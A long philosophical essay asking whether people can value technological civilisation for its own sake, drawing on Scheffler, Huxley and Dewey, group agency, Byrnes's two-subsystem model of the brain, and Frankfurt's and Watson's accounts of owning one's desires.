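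In a note, Scheffler discusses the opposite case, in which human beings disappear and a new species of intelligent beings replaces them. He thinks these beings might be some consolation if they shared our values and kept up our traditions, but he doubts that they would seem as good to us as the survival of our own species. He also thinks that human survival would matter to us even if later generations changed our values in ways we would dislike. His lectures therefore support an attachment to future human beings more directly than one to their laboratories and parliaments.

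Scheffler's account of traditions is more relevant to the question. He describes a tradition as a practice that people organise to preserve what they value for longer than one lifetime. Its members can think of themselves as custodians of something that later members will inherit. Science fits this description fairly well. Scheffler also sees something close to a conceptual link between valuing a thing and wanting it to last, and he distinguishes valuing a thing from merely believing that it is valuable. Many people believe that Sanskrit scholarship is valuable, but those who value it are also disposed to feel distress when a department closes, to think the distress justified, and to see a reason to act. By this standard, a person can value a science or a legal system for its own sake.

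### What would the loss of meaning show?

Even if people in an infertile world did lose heart, they might be making a mistake. Scheffler separates three claims: that people's interest in their activities depends on *believing* that others will live after them, that the *value* of those activities depends on whether others actually will, and that people are *justified* in caring about the activities only if others will. Suppose a drug could make everyone in the infertile world believe that babies were on the way. They would go back to work enthusiastically, but someone offered the drug beforehand would probably not think it could make the work worthwhile. Scheffler infers that we tacitly accept all three claims. He admits that we could still be wrong about value and justification, and he is less certain about scholarship than about cancer research. A historian who abandoned a study of Bulgarian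 military history might have discovered that its value depended on human history continuing, or might just be depressed.

The lectures became part of the book *Death and the Afterlife*, which includes responses by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Frankfurt expected whatever people value for its own sake to stay important in the face of extinction, and Wolf was sceptical too. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that both scenarios might leave value and meaning robustly intact. These replies imply that someone can value the activities a civilisation makes possible without valuing the civilisation for itself. If a physicist loves understanding the universe for its own sake, the last physicist on Earth could love it just as much. Physics is a final value for such a person,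 but its continuation adds nothing essential to that value.

Another reply to Scheffler distinguishes how good a person's life is from what that person has reason to regret. People in an infertile world might find enough other worthwhile things to do, such as making music or looking after friends, that their lives would be no worse overall. They could still have reason to regret that nobody would come after them. If so, their lack of despair would not prove that people cared about the future only as a means to other things.

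Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, accepts that people can reasonably care more about a future humanity than about themselves, and explains this by attachment. He attributes a different explanation to Scheffler, that meaning in our lives depends on contributing to the welfare of later people. This makes the future partly a means, because I need someone to benefit if my life is to have meaning. But people can be attached to something without contributing to it. The Notre Dame review mentions the end of Janáček's opera *The Cunning Little Vixen*, where a frog jumps onto a grieving forester's lap and turns out to be the grandson of a frog from the first act. The forester did nothing for the frogs, but their continued existence still eases his grief. Someone who had contributed nothing to astronomy could be attached to it in the same way, and would be a much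 clearer case of valuing part of civilisation for itself than an astronomer who wants a legacy.

A different objection is that humanity will end sooner or later, as Scheffler accepts. If an activity matters only when it helps later people do things that matter, then nothing the last generation does matters, because it has no later people to help. The generation before it then helped only people whose activities did not matter, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, including ours. Mark Johnston, in a review for Boston Review, compares this dependence to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors relies on money from the next. Scheffler can answer this because he allows that some things would still matter in an infertile world, including relief from severe pain and, to a considerable extent, friendship. So if the second-last generation invented a painkiller, it would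 benefit the last one. This answer preserves the value of medical research, but it also means that the continuation of civilisation cannot be the only thing worth having, since some of what happens within it must be worthwhile even if nothing follows.

### Huxley's garden and Dewey's reply

People could value civilisation for itself without that value opposing their drives, but the biologist T. H. Huxley argued in an 1893 lecture that the two conflict. He contrasted the "cosmic process", the working of nature that includes the struggle for existence, with the "ethical process", by which people in societies restrain that struggle. In his account, humans succeeded in nature partly by grabbing what they could, holding on to it and destroying whatever stood in their way. These tendencies became defects in organised society, where people call them sins, punish them as crimes and would gladly be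 rid of them, but still have them. Ethical conduct requires self-restraint and help for others, and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it.

He also denied that people could learn what to value from evolution. The thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does, since their motives evolved too. "Fittest" does not mean "best", since if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

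Huxley later compared civilisation to a walled garden. The gardener pulls up the native plants, puts in others and improves the soil, and if the work stops, the weeds come back. The American philosopher John Dewey, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), accepted the need for constant work but argued that the gardener uses one part of nature to control another, since the vegetables grow wild somewhere and the water is ordinary water.

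Dewey applied the same reasoning to human motives. He thought the impulses of "the tiger and the ape" were neither good nor bad in themselves, and that people make both virtues and vices out of them. In his view, a reformer who gives up comfort, and for a time even social approval, shows as much self-assertion as a bully. He thought the conflict people feel is between habits that suited former conditions and actions that present conditions require. He compared this to animals moving from water to land, which had to adapt to a new environment but did not have to fight the old one.

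Dewey added that "fit" should refer to all the conditions in which people now live, including their laws and ideals. He imagined the leader of an early band arguing against killing its weak and aged members, because looking after them would teach the band to plan ahead and make it more loyal, which would help it against its enemies. In that case, the kind policy would also help the band succeed in the struggle for existence.

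Dewey has the stronger argument about which motives civilisation is built from. Huxley himself lists sociability, curiosity and imitativeness among the qualities that humans share with the ape and the tiger, and a civilisation could not last without them. He also conceded in a note that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic process, just as a governor is part of the steam engine it regulates. But the source of a motive does not determine what a person does with it, since the same anger can lead to a brawl or to years of campaigning for safer factories.

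Dewey went too far when he said that the person fittest for the whole of existing conditions is the best. In a society built on slavery, a contented slaveholder may fit the laws, the economy and the prevailing ideals much better than an abolitionist. Dewey also required fitness to include readiness for coming changes, which would count in favour of an abolitionist whose cause is about to win but not of someone who condemned slavery a thousand years before its abolition. If that earlier critic was right, people need a standard for judging a society other than fitness for living in it, and Huxley was correct to deny that evolution supplies one.

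### Knowledge that nobody designed

Dewey thought that selection continues in human societies, though seldom through death. Parents, teachers and public opinion encourage some ways of acting and punish others, so behaviour can change within one lifetime without any change to the body. Later researchers developed a similar idea into the theory of cultural evolution, which suggests that much of civilisation came about without anyone intending it.

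The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with bitter manioc, an Amazonian root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape it, grate it, wash it to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it leaves enough poison to harm people who eat the root for years. A cook who skipped the slow steps would save hours and notice nothing wrong for a long time. The method lasted because each generation copied the one before it, including steps whose purpose nobody could have explained. Improvements could accumulate one at a time, so no single person needed to understand the whole procedure to invent it.

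The best argument for this explanation applies it to civilisation as well as manioc. The farmers who first used ploughs wanted to turn soil, and the merchants who improved bookkeeping wanted to know who owed them money, so none of them was choosing an industrial society. Groups with more productive techniques and stronger institutions then grew, conquered their neighbours or attracted imitators. Even a people that disliked guns, factories and standing armies could adopt them because its neighbours had. Civilisation could therefore spread across the world against the wishes of most of the people who built it.

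That conclusion concerns only how civilisation arose. Nobody designed the English language either, but a poet may love it for itself, and its speakers may make sacrifices to keep it alive. People also plan much of what they now add to civilisation. For example, governments set research budgets and doctors organise vaccination campaigns. Dewey regarded such conscious foresight as the main difference between human change and animal evolution.

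Cultural evolution may have shaped the attachment as well as its object. Dynomight suspects that someone who grew up where people saw having babies as gauche would want children less, and that someone from a community that treated children as the purpose of life would want them much more. Similarly, the daughter of two scientists may value science because of what her parents praised at dinner. Such a value need not come from any drive, but neither is it automatically reflective. (Whether a belief that spreads by copying can belong to the person who holds it is a separate problem.)

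### Can a civilisation have values of its own?

People sometimes say that a civilisation values knowledge or freedom, as if it could do so whatever its members thought. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use a problem called the *discursive dilemma* to argue that some organised groups have attitudes that we cannot simply infer from their members' attitudes.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) takes an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether to give a convicted defendant a new trial. The law requires one if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the defendant to confess. The judges vote as follows.

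| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | New trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent. Judges A and B both favour a new trial, but for different reasons, so only one of the three judges accepts each reason while two accept the conclusion. The majority opinions are therefore inconsistent when taken together, because most judges find no inadmissible evidence, most find no forced confession, and most still favour a new trial.

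The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises and applying the law to the results. It then refuses a new trial, although two of its three judges believe the defendant should have one. Alternatively, it can vote only on the conclusion and grant the new trial, but then it has no reason for its ruling that a majority of the judges accept. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by public debate does not determine which method a group should use. A court that has to publish its reasons and treat later defendants consistently has a strong motive for voting on the premises. If it does, we can predict its rulings better from its past findings than from its judges' opinions about each defendant.

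The refusal still depends on what the judges think, because it follows from their votes on the premises by a fixed rule. Flanagan (2017) makes this kind of objection to List and Pettit. Their argument, as Flanagan reconstructs it, relies on the unstated assumption that a group's intention need not follow from its members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting. Flanagan rejects that assumption and concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational. Even on this view, a court can still reach a judgement that most of its members reject when they consider the same question.

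List and Pettit count a group as an agent if it has something that works as a picture of the world, something that works as a set of aims, and a way of processing both and acting on them. A commercial company can meet this standard because it has accounts, a strategy, a board that can notice when two policies conflict and drop one, and employees who carry out the board's decisions. An ethnic group as such does not meet it, however much its members have in common.

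In this respect technological civilisation is more like an ethnic group than a company. It has no list of members and no meeting where they could vote on a premise. It contains states with opposing aims and companies that try to ruin one another. Markets combine millions of choices into prices, but a price is not a judgement, and no one is responsible for making prices consistent with a set of aims. Researchers often reach a consensus, and expert panels write it down, but neither can commit the rest of the world to acting on it. The United Nations comes closest to a general procedure, since its General Assembly can debate and adopt resolutions. But only states vote there, and most of its resolutions do not bind them.

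So courts, universities and companies within a civilisation may hold values in List and Pettit's sense, including some that most of their members would not choose individually. A university might refuse to close its department of ancient languages because of commitments it made over many years, even if most of its present staff would rather spend the money elsewhere. Civilisation as a whole has no way of making or keeping such a commitment. If it has value for its own sake, people or particular institutions must be the ones who value it.

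## Can "we" be identified with one part of the brain?

If only people and some of their institutions can value a civilisation, it matters which motives we count as a person's own. A popular answer is that "we" are the part of the brain that thinks, while hunger, lust and the wish for status belong to an older part that we share with other animals. The second gap, between drives and reflective values, would then be a gap between two parts of the brain. A scientist who skips lunch to finish an experiment would be acting on her own wish and resisting a hunger that is in her brain but is not part of her.

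The entrepreneur and computer engineer Jeff Hawkins gave a modern version of this answer in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), a book about the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he writes that the neocortex allows humans to "devote our lives to philosophy, mathematics, poetry". He calls the rest of the brain the "old brain" and explains in one subsection how the neocortex can thwart it.

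### The reptile that isn't there

The best-known version of this picture has three layers instead of two. From 1959, the American researcher Paul MacLean argued that humans have a reptilian brain for basic instincts such as courtship and defending a home, a "limbic system" that mammals evolved for emotions, and an outer layer for language and reasoning. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea in *The Dragons of Eden*, which won a Pulitzer Prize.

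MacLean tested the theory by operating on animals. When he removed part of the supposed reptilian brain from a male monkey, the monkey stopped making aggressive gestures at its own reflection. According to McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, critics replied that his results had other explanations and that he seemed to be looking only for confirmation. The theory has nevertheless survived in teaching. In one survey of 20 introductory psychology textbooks, most discussed the evolution of the brain, and almost all of those repeated the mistake.

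Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, reject the claims that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones and that these additions gave animals new and more complex mental abilities. They write that specialists in the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject these claims, and that neurobiologists discredited the layered picture long ago. Reptiles also have a limbic system, and the neocortex is a modified version of a structure found in reptiles. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, compare the neocortex to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with different proportions rather than a new organ on top of a snout.

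The layers do not match separate functions either. Steffen and colleagues point out that the hippocampus, part of the supposedly emotional layer, mainly serves memory, and that emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) extends the criticism to any attempt to separate "cognitive" regions from the rest, because all behaviour depends on several regions working together.

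The conflict between desires is still real. People eat a second bowl of ice cream and regret it, but they cannot attribute the eating to an ancient reptilian part of the brain and the regret to a part that evolved more recently in humans.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, also divides the brain in two, but according to how its circuits get their settings. Experience sets the circuits of the *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. This subsystem starts out untrained, so at first it may do no more than make a baby twitch. Over the years it builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. Evolution has fixed most of the settings in the *steering subsystem*, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. This subsystem produces the reactions an animal needs from birth and sends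 the reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem comes to pursue.

Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, which Byrnes last revised in January 2026, presents this breakdown as a hypothesis.

The researcher Adam Marblestone, who explains the model in Asterisk magazine, uses squirrels to show what steering does. The learning parts of a squirrel's brain have largely the same structure as ours. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because their steering subsystems reward different things.

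The steering subsystem also needs its own senses. Genes cannot specify which cells in a mouse's cortex will come to represent a hawk, since that depends on what the mouse learns. So they cannot connect those cells to the muscles for running away. Instead, a separate visual area in the brainstem detects an expanding dark shape overhead, and the mouse runs before it has learned anything about hawks.

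### How a new food becomes a goal

Suppose a woman tries her neighbour's plum dumplings for the first time. In Byrnes's model, taste signals reach both subsystems. Her brainstem responds to the sugar and fat as it would to those in any other food, and sends a strong reward signal to the learning subsystem. The learning subsystem then links the activity that represents the dumplings, including their smell and name, with reward.

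Byrnes proposes that circuits called *Thought Assessors* form such links. Each one receives signals from many cells in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one action of the steering subsystem, such as making the mouth water. Connections that do not improve the prediction weaken. One assessor predicts how rewarding a thought will be.

A week later, the woman happens to think of the dumplings. Her assessors predict salivation and reward, so the thought is attractive before she has eaten anything. She looks for a recipe, finds that plums are out of season, and crosses town to a shop that sells them frozen. Her learning subsystem made this plan. Her steering subsystem contributed an inborn reaction to sugar and fat, but it does not represent recipes, seasons or shops.

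Marblestone uses the same mechanism to explain the shame of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. No inherited circuit can represent "scientist", but an assessor can learn to connect that idea with an inborn reaction. A chemist's devotion to chemistry might develop similarly, from curiosity and the pleasure of being respected.

### Who wants the dumplings?

The woman did not decide to start wanting plum dumplings. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020), Byrnes calls this sort of change "a bit creepy". People who thought they had a solid identity could turn out to be puppets who would want entirely different things if the rewards had come at other times.

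It is hard to make us independent of our drives by identifying "us" with the learning subsystem, because signals from elsewhere in the brain would still keep changing what we want. Byrnes holds that all motivation, including the wish to understand the universe, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. On that view, a self without the steering subsystem would have no reason to prefer philosophy to ice cream.

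Hawkins's account has the same difficulty. He compares the neocortex to a map, which can show a traveller the way but has no desires. Byrnes points out that if "we" were only this map, we could not aspire to a better future or plot against the old brain.

"We" also cannot be the steering subsystem alone. It has no concept of a daughter, a debt or a court of law, so a self confined to it could not want most of the things people make plans about.

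Byrnes welcomes some of these changes and fears others, as with the new food and the nihilistic philosophers in the comments on *Inner alignment in the brain*. In another discussion, Byrnes was untroubled by the prospect of losing the taste for chocolate. But if "making the world a better place" ever came to feel empty, Byrnes would want whatever brain changes would make it fulfilling again, and would vow today to make them. Byrnes wondered whether the cases differ because improving the world concerns other people, or because it wins praise and matters to one's self-image, but did not settle on an answer.

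Another participant in that discussion regarded the steering signals as "my true values". If eating a marvellous cake for ever sounded wonderful beforehand but then felt meaningless, this person would trust the feeling over the earlier guess. Byrnes asked whether the commenter would still eat the cake if it contained a tiny robot that replaced the feeling of meaninglessness with one of deep fulfilment, and the commenter said no. So even someone who trusts these signals may do so only while the signals respond to the experience itself.

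The commenter's attitude also exposes a risk in Byrnes's vow. Suppose a man devotes himself to arranging marriages because he thinks they make people happy. The work may begin to feel hollow because he has noticed that the couples are miserable, in which case a vow to restore the old feeling would protect a mistake. But if the work feels hollow only because he is ill or exhausted, the vow might preserve something he has good reason to care about. The subsystem that produced the feeling does not determine which case he is in.

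People can also foresee how an experience will change them. Byrnes gives the example of refusing to try a drug for fear of addiction. This works because thinking about the drug does not create the craving, whereas taking it might. Someone who refuses is reflecting on their own steering and using that knowledge to prevent a new goal from forming. But in Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem also makes the fear of addiction motivating, perhaps through earlier rewards from health and friendship.

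### The self that plans

In his Astral Codex Ten post on willpower, Scott Alexander suggests a narrower candidate for the self, the mind's planning module. He says it feels as though "I" am this module, which makes long-term plans and then struggles against instincts. Which side wins depends partly on built-in rules and partly on which has been better at getting rewards in the past.

Alexander is not sure the story is true. Someone trying not to binge on Doritos can still feel the craving for them. If "I" were only the planner, it would be hard to explain why I feel the craving as well as the effort to resist it. Alexander therefore wonders whether the "I" that exerts willpower is the same as the "I" of conscious experience.

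Planning can serve any desire, including a craving. The woman who crossed town for frozen plums planned carefully, and so does a man who hides whisky around the house. If the planner is the self, the man is most himself when choosing the hiding places, and the disgust that makes him pour the whisky away is an intrusion. So defining "us" as the planner doesn't reliably put reflective values on our side and drives on the other.

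Byrnes explains the struggle without assigning the two sides to different parts of the brain. Suppose a tired man is deciding whether to go to the gym. His steering subsystem makes the thought of exercise unpleasant and the thought of being healthy pleasant. His learning subsystem can present the trip in various ways, such as "I will go to the gym and get healthy", and he goes if one of them is attractive enough overall. Inborn rewards support both sides, though he may feel that his reason is fighting his body.

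Byrnes also has an explanation for why the search for a better description usually favours the gym over the sofa. Thoughts about a choice one is proud of tend to lead to more pleasant thoughts, so the search continues, whereas thoughts about breaking a promise to oneself soon lead to unpleasant ones, which end the search.

Alexander objected that stimulants make it easier for him to follow his nobler motives and alcohol makes it harder, as if the nobler and baser motives had different sources. Byrnes replied that the steering subsystem may penalise any plan that requires concentration, especially when a person is tired. Homework and exercise would then become harder to choose, and so would the mental work of making them attractive. Both explanations fit Alexander's experiences. An experiment could distinguish between them by offering people a noble act that takes no effort and a base one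 that takes a lot. If Byrnes is right, tiredness should make the base act less likely.

### Evidence for the division

Byrnes divides the brain differently from MacLean. MacLean's limbic layer included both the amygdala and the hypothalamus, whereas Byrnes puts the amygdala with the cortex, because it learns, and the hypothalamus with the brainstem. Neither of Byrnes's subsystems is a late addition. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, adopt the same division and note that the ancestor of all vertebrates had both parts. Even fruit flies have a learning centre. Chen and Macosko also place compassion, social bonding and curiosity in the steering subsystem, alongside "base" motives.

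Their main evidence comes from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells into thousands of types by the genes active in them. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex.

Chen and Macosko argue that this is what we should expect if the two subsystems do different jobs. A general-purpose learner can improve by adding copies of the same circuit. Over about six million years, the cortex in the human line doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's, largely by this kind of copying. But an inborn behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order without the animal breathing in its food. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error might choke first.

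The cell counts fit Byrnes's model but do not establish it. The deep regions contain more specialised parts, but a region could need these to control breathing and swallowing without determining what an animal wants. The counts also do not show that the cortex starts out untrained. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not an independent test of the model, because they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

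We learn more about motivation from experiments that stimulate the deep regions. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. In case studies of patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity. These results suggest that more than crude appetites depends on the deep brain. But they don't show that the deep regions produce such feelings alone, because stimulating them also affects activity elsewhere in the brain.

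Thought Assessors have less support. Marblestone cites studies of songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from an older bird. This shows that a reward signal can depend on something learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. This arrangement might be a simple version of many assessors working side by side. Marblestone still calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects.

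The objection that brain regions work together still applies to anyone who uses Byrnes's model to locate the self in one part of the brain. Byrnes does not claim that either subsystem could run a human life alone. The woman would not want dumplings without both the inborn reaction and the learned idea.

### Can anatomy decide?

Suppose later research confirms the model completely, and a doctor who has looked after patients for thirty years learns that her compassion depends on cells in her hypothalamus. If "we" are the learning subsystem, she should conclude that the compassion was never hers. If researchers then found that the cells were actually in the cortex, she should conclude that it was hers after all. Both conclusions would be absurd, because the way she cares for her patients hasn't changed.

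Discoveries about the brain can still matter to whether a motive is someone's own. Imagine that surgeons stimulate a patient's midbrain and he suddenly wants to give away his savings. His family would be right to stop him from signing anything while the current is on. A good reason to stop him is that the wish lasts only as long as the current and has no connection with anything else he cares about. The location of the stimulated cells is not the reason, since his everyday generosity may depend on the same cells.

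Even after a lasting change in the steering subsystem, a person's desires can still be their own. According to Chen and Macosko, puberty changes the strength of inborn drives. A boy who thought kissing was ridiculous at ten may think about little else at fifteen. He did not choose the change and might have been appalled by the prospect, but few people would say the new desire is not his.

Anatomy cannot settle which motives are ours, though it can rule out some accounts of their origin. If Byrnes is right, the drives influence every part of the brain with which anyone values technological civilisation. It could still be a value that the drives do not share, in the sense that no drive is directed at it. A woman's determination to get out of debt depends on inborn rewards, but no inborn circuit represents debt. An astronomer's wish that astronomy continue after her death may be similar. To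 find out whether that wish is more truly hers than her hunger, we would have to ask how she regards each, as philosophers who write about the ownership of desires have done.

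## Does approving of a desire on reflection make it ours?

A thirty-four-year-old engineer designs barriers that protect coastal towns from flooding. She thinks the work is worth doing and expects the barriers to outlast her. The work keeps her at remote sites for months at a time, and after several years of thought she has decided not to have children. She uses contraception. But she also longs for a child, most strongly when she holds her sister's baby, and the longing has not faded since she decided.

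Several philosophers have looked at how a person regards her own desires to decide which are really hers. A brain scan could not tell us this. If the engineer's approval makes the career hers, and her refusal to act on the longing makes it foreign to her, then she herself supports the barriers and only a drive conflicts with them.

In one sense both desires are hers, since nobody else has them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt dismissed this as "only a gross literal truth", in a passage that Scanlon quotes. When a man's arm jerks in a spasm, the movement occurs in his body, but he does not make it. Frankfurt thought a passion could occur in someone's mind in much the same way.

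### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, explains the difference through desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition.

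A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a desire for the drug to understand his patients better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might sensibly make sure that he couldn't. He has a second-order desire to want the drug but no second-order volition, which would require him to want that desire to move him to act.

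Frankfurt then compares two addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt argues that by taking sides, the addict makes that desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the craving. He can then meaningfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his. The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a *wanton*. He may also have some wish to abstain, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons. Since a wanton can reason and plan, this account avoids the difficulty of treating the planning part of the mind as the self.

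Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it weakened. He could not stop if he wanted to, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because he also wants the craving to move him. A desire can therefore be irresistible and still be a person's own. The same would be true of an evolved drive. A mother who is glad to be moved by love for her baby owns that love as fully as the engineer owns her ambition.

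The engineer wants a child and wants to build barriers, and she wants to act on the desire to build. Frankfurt gives a very similar example of a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. So the desire to build is more truly hers than the longing for a child. If she skipped her contraceptive one night, half on purpose, and was horrified in the morning, the longing would have moved her against her will, as the craving moves the unwilling addict.

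It is less clear that she has withdrawn from the longing. Suppose a harmless pill would remove it for good. The unwilling addict would take such a pill at once. The engineer might refuse, because she would rather feel the loss than become someone to whom children mean nothing. She would resemble the doctor, who wants to have a desire that he does not want to act on. Frankfurt's theory identifies the desire that she wants to guide her, but a person can refuse to be guided by a desire and still want to keep it.

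Frankfurt's kind of approval also requires very little thought. In a note, he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. Someone who decided in an afternoon that ambition should rule her life would pass his test just as well as the engineer, who has thought for years. A reflective value requires more thought than Frankfurt's test does, and the engineer has done that thinking.

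### Judgements, or more desires?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, questions why a desire should have special authority because it is about another desire. He objects that second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. On site, the engineer wants ambition to rule her, but at her sister's house she may want to be someone the longing could win over. Her second-order desires would then conflict, and a third-order desire to settle that conflict could have a rival too.

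Frankfurt foresaw the regress and answered that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means refusing to consider desires of a higher order. If the commitment is what makes the desire the person's own, he adds, it could just as well be a commitment to a course of action, and the higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

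Watson therefore distinguishes *valuing* something from merely desiring it. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both see no value at all in what they want to do, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. These values, together with beliefs about the facts, lead to judgements about what is best to do. When something else moves a person to act against those judgements, their own will prevents them from doing what they think is best.

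In Watson's view, people usually begin by asking which action is worth taking, not which of their desires should prevail. The engineer asked whether flood barriers were worth ten years of her life. She judged that they were, and so she wanted her ambition to prevail. This second-order volition came from her judgement and did not give the judgement its authority.

Watson also explains why values are closer to the self than urges. People can reject some of their values, but only on the basis of others they still hold. Anyone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint from which to decide anything. The squash player, however, can disown his urge entirely without giving up any of his judgements.

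On this view, whether the longing is the engineer's own depends on what she thinks of having children. Watson compares two men who give up sex. One thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and from his own point of view he loses nothing by resisting them. The other has concluded that celibacy will be the most fulfilling life for him, but he sees some value in sex and counts its absence as a loss. The engineer might be like the first man and regard her longing as a hormonal nuisance. More probably she is like the second, and thinks that bringing up a child would be a fine way to spend her life, though not as good as working on the barriers. In that case she values what she longs for, and the longing is not foreign to her.

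Some things are valuable to people only because they have the appetites they have. Watson points out that most of us would feel a loss if tasteless capsules abolished hunger, even if we were well nourished. In a footnote, he repeats a report that H. G. Wells saw sex and the attainment of a world society as the two great themes of his life. Someone who reflects as Wells did can count both a drive and a civilisation among the things that matter most to them.

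Desires that come from upbringing don't automatically count as values either. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of divorce, or of moving away from the family, without seeing any justification for the guilt. Watson treats such feelings like appetites, because they too persist regardless of what the person judges. This could reverse the conclusion about the engineer. If her father always wanted an engineer in the family, and the only reason she can find for her career when she is calm is that leaving it would disappoint him, then the ambition is the foreign desire, and the wish for a child may be the value.

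The test works only if the engineer can recognise when she is calm. Watson admits that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts. With the baby in her arms, she may believe that nothing matters as much as having a child, and a week later she may think she was carried away. But the excitement of winning a contract can colour her judgement too. If she considered the question only on days when work was going well, she would keep getting the same answer, but it would be poor evidence of what she values when calm.

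### When can she stop asking?

In later essays, Frankfurt tried to show that a person can stop the regress without stopping arbitrarily. In one comparison, someone who has added up a column of figures twice and got the same answer may stop because she is confident she would get it again. Similarly, a person may stop questioning a commitment when she expects that further questions would only confirm it.

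Later still, in *The Faintest Passion*, he gave up the idea that identifying with a desire takes a special act of commitment. A person need only be *satisfied* with the desire, meaning she has no active tendency to change her condition. Because satisfaction is an absence of restlessness rather than another desire, it does not need a higher desire to approve it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe wholeheartedness, on this later view, as a property of the individual that ambivalence eliminates.

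Frankfurt describes an ambivalent person as "simultaneously on both sides of the struggle within himself". Both sides belong wholly to the person's will. If the engineer keeps reopening her decision, first hoping that the longing will fade and then half hoping that she will give in to it, she is ambivalent in this way, and the longing is part of her. But she might also long for a child without being restless about it. She may have accepted the longing as a consequence of the life she chose, much as an emigrant can miss home for forty years and never think of going back. In that case, she is wholehearted about her career despite the longing.

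Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that these ideas stop the regress but argues that satisfaction is too weak a criterion for being a person. It could also be too weak a criterion for owning a desire. If the engineer's sixty-hour weeks left her too tired to wish for anything different, she would have no tendency to change, but her exhaustion would hardly make the career more her own. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, thinks Frankfurt's later analysis fails because it still relies on people's attitudes towards their own desires. Other people can shape those attitudes. Suppose that a manipulative employer had flattered the engineer for years until she could not imagine another life. She would be satisfied, but anyone who knew the story would doubt that her satisfaction was enough to make the career her own.

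### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up among people who regard this as theft, and he believes them. He decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes, he lies to the slave-catchers, letting them think the man on his raft is his father and has smallpox. Afterwards, he is sure he did wrong by not turning Jim in.

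By Watson's test, or Frankfurt's early one, Huck seems to side with the slaveholders on principle and to act kindly only because an urge overcame him. Yet most readers admire Huck himself for what he did. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement *akrasia*. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) discuss "inverse akrasia", in which someone does the right thing despite a conscious conviction that it is wrong. They argue that theories which identify the real self with reflective reason or higher-order volitions cannot explain why such a person deserves praise.

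They propose that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an action are integrated into the whole personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires, whether or not the person approves of it. Huck's loyalty to Jim has grown over weeks of shared danger, and when he tries to decide what to do, he keeps remembering how good Jim has been to him. The loyalty would be just as deep even if Huck disowned it completely.

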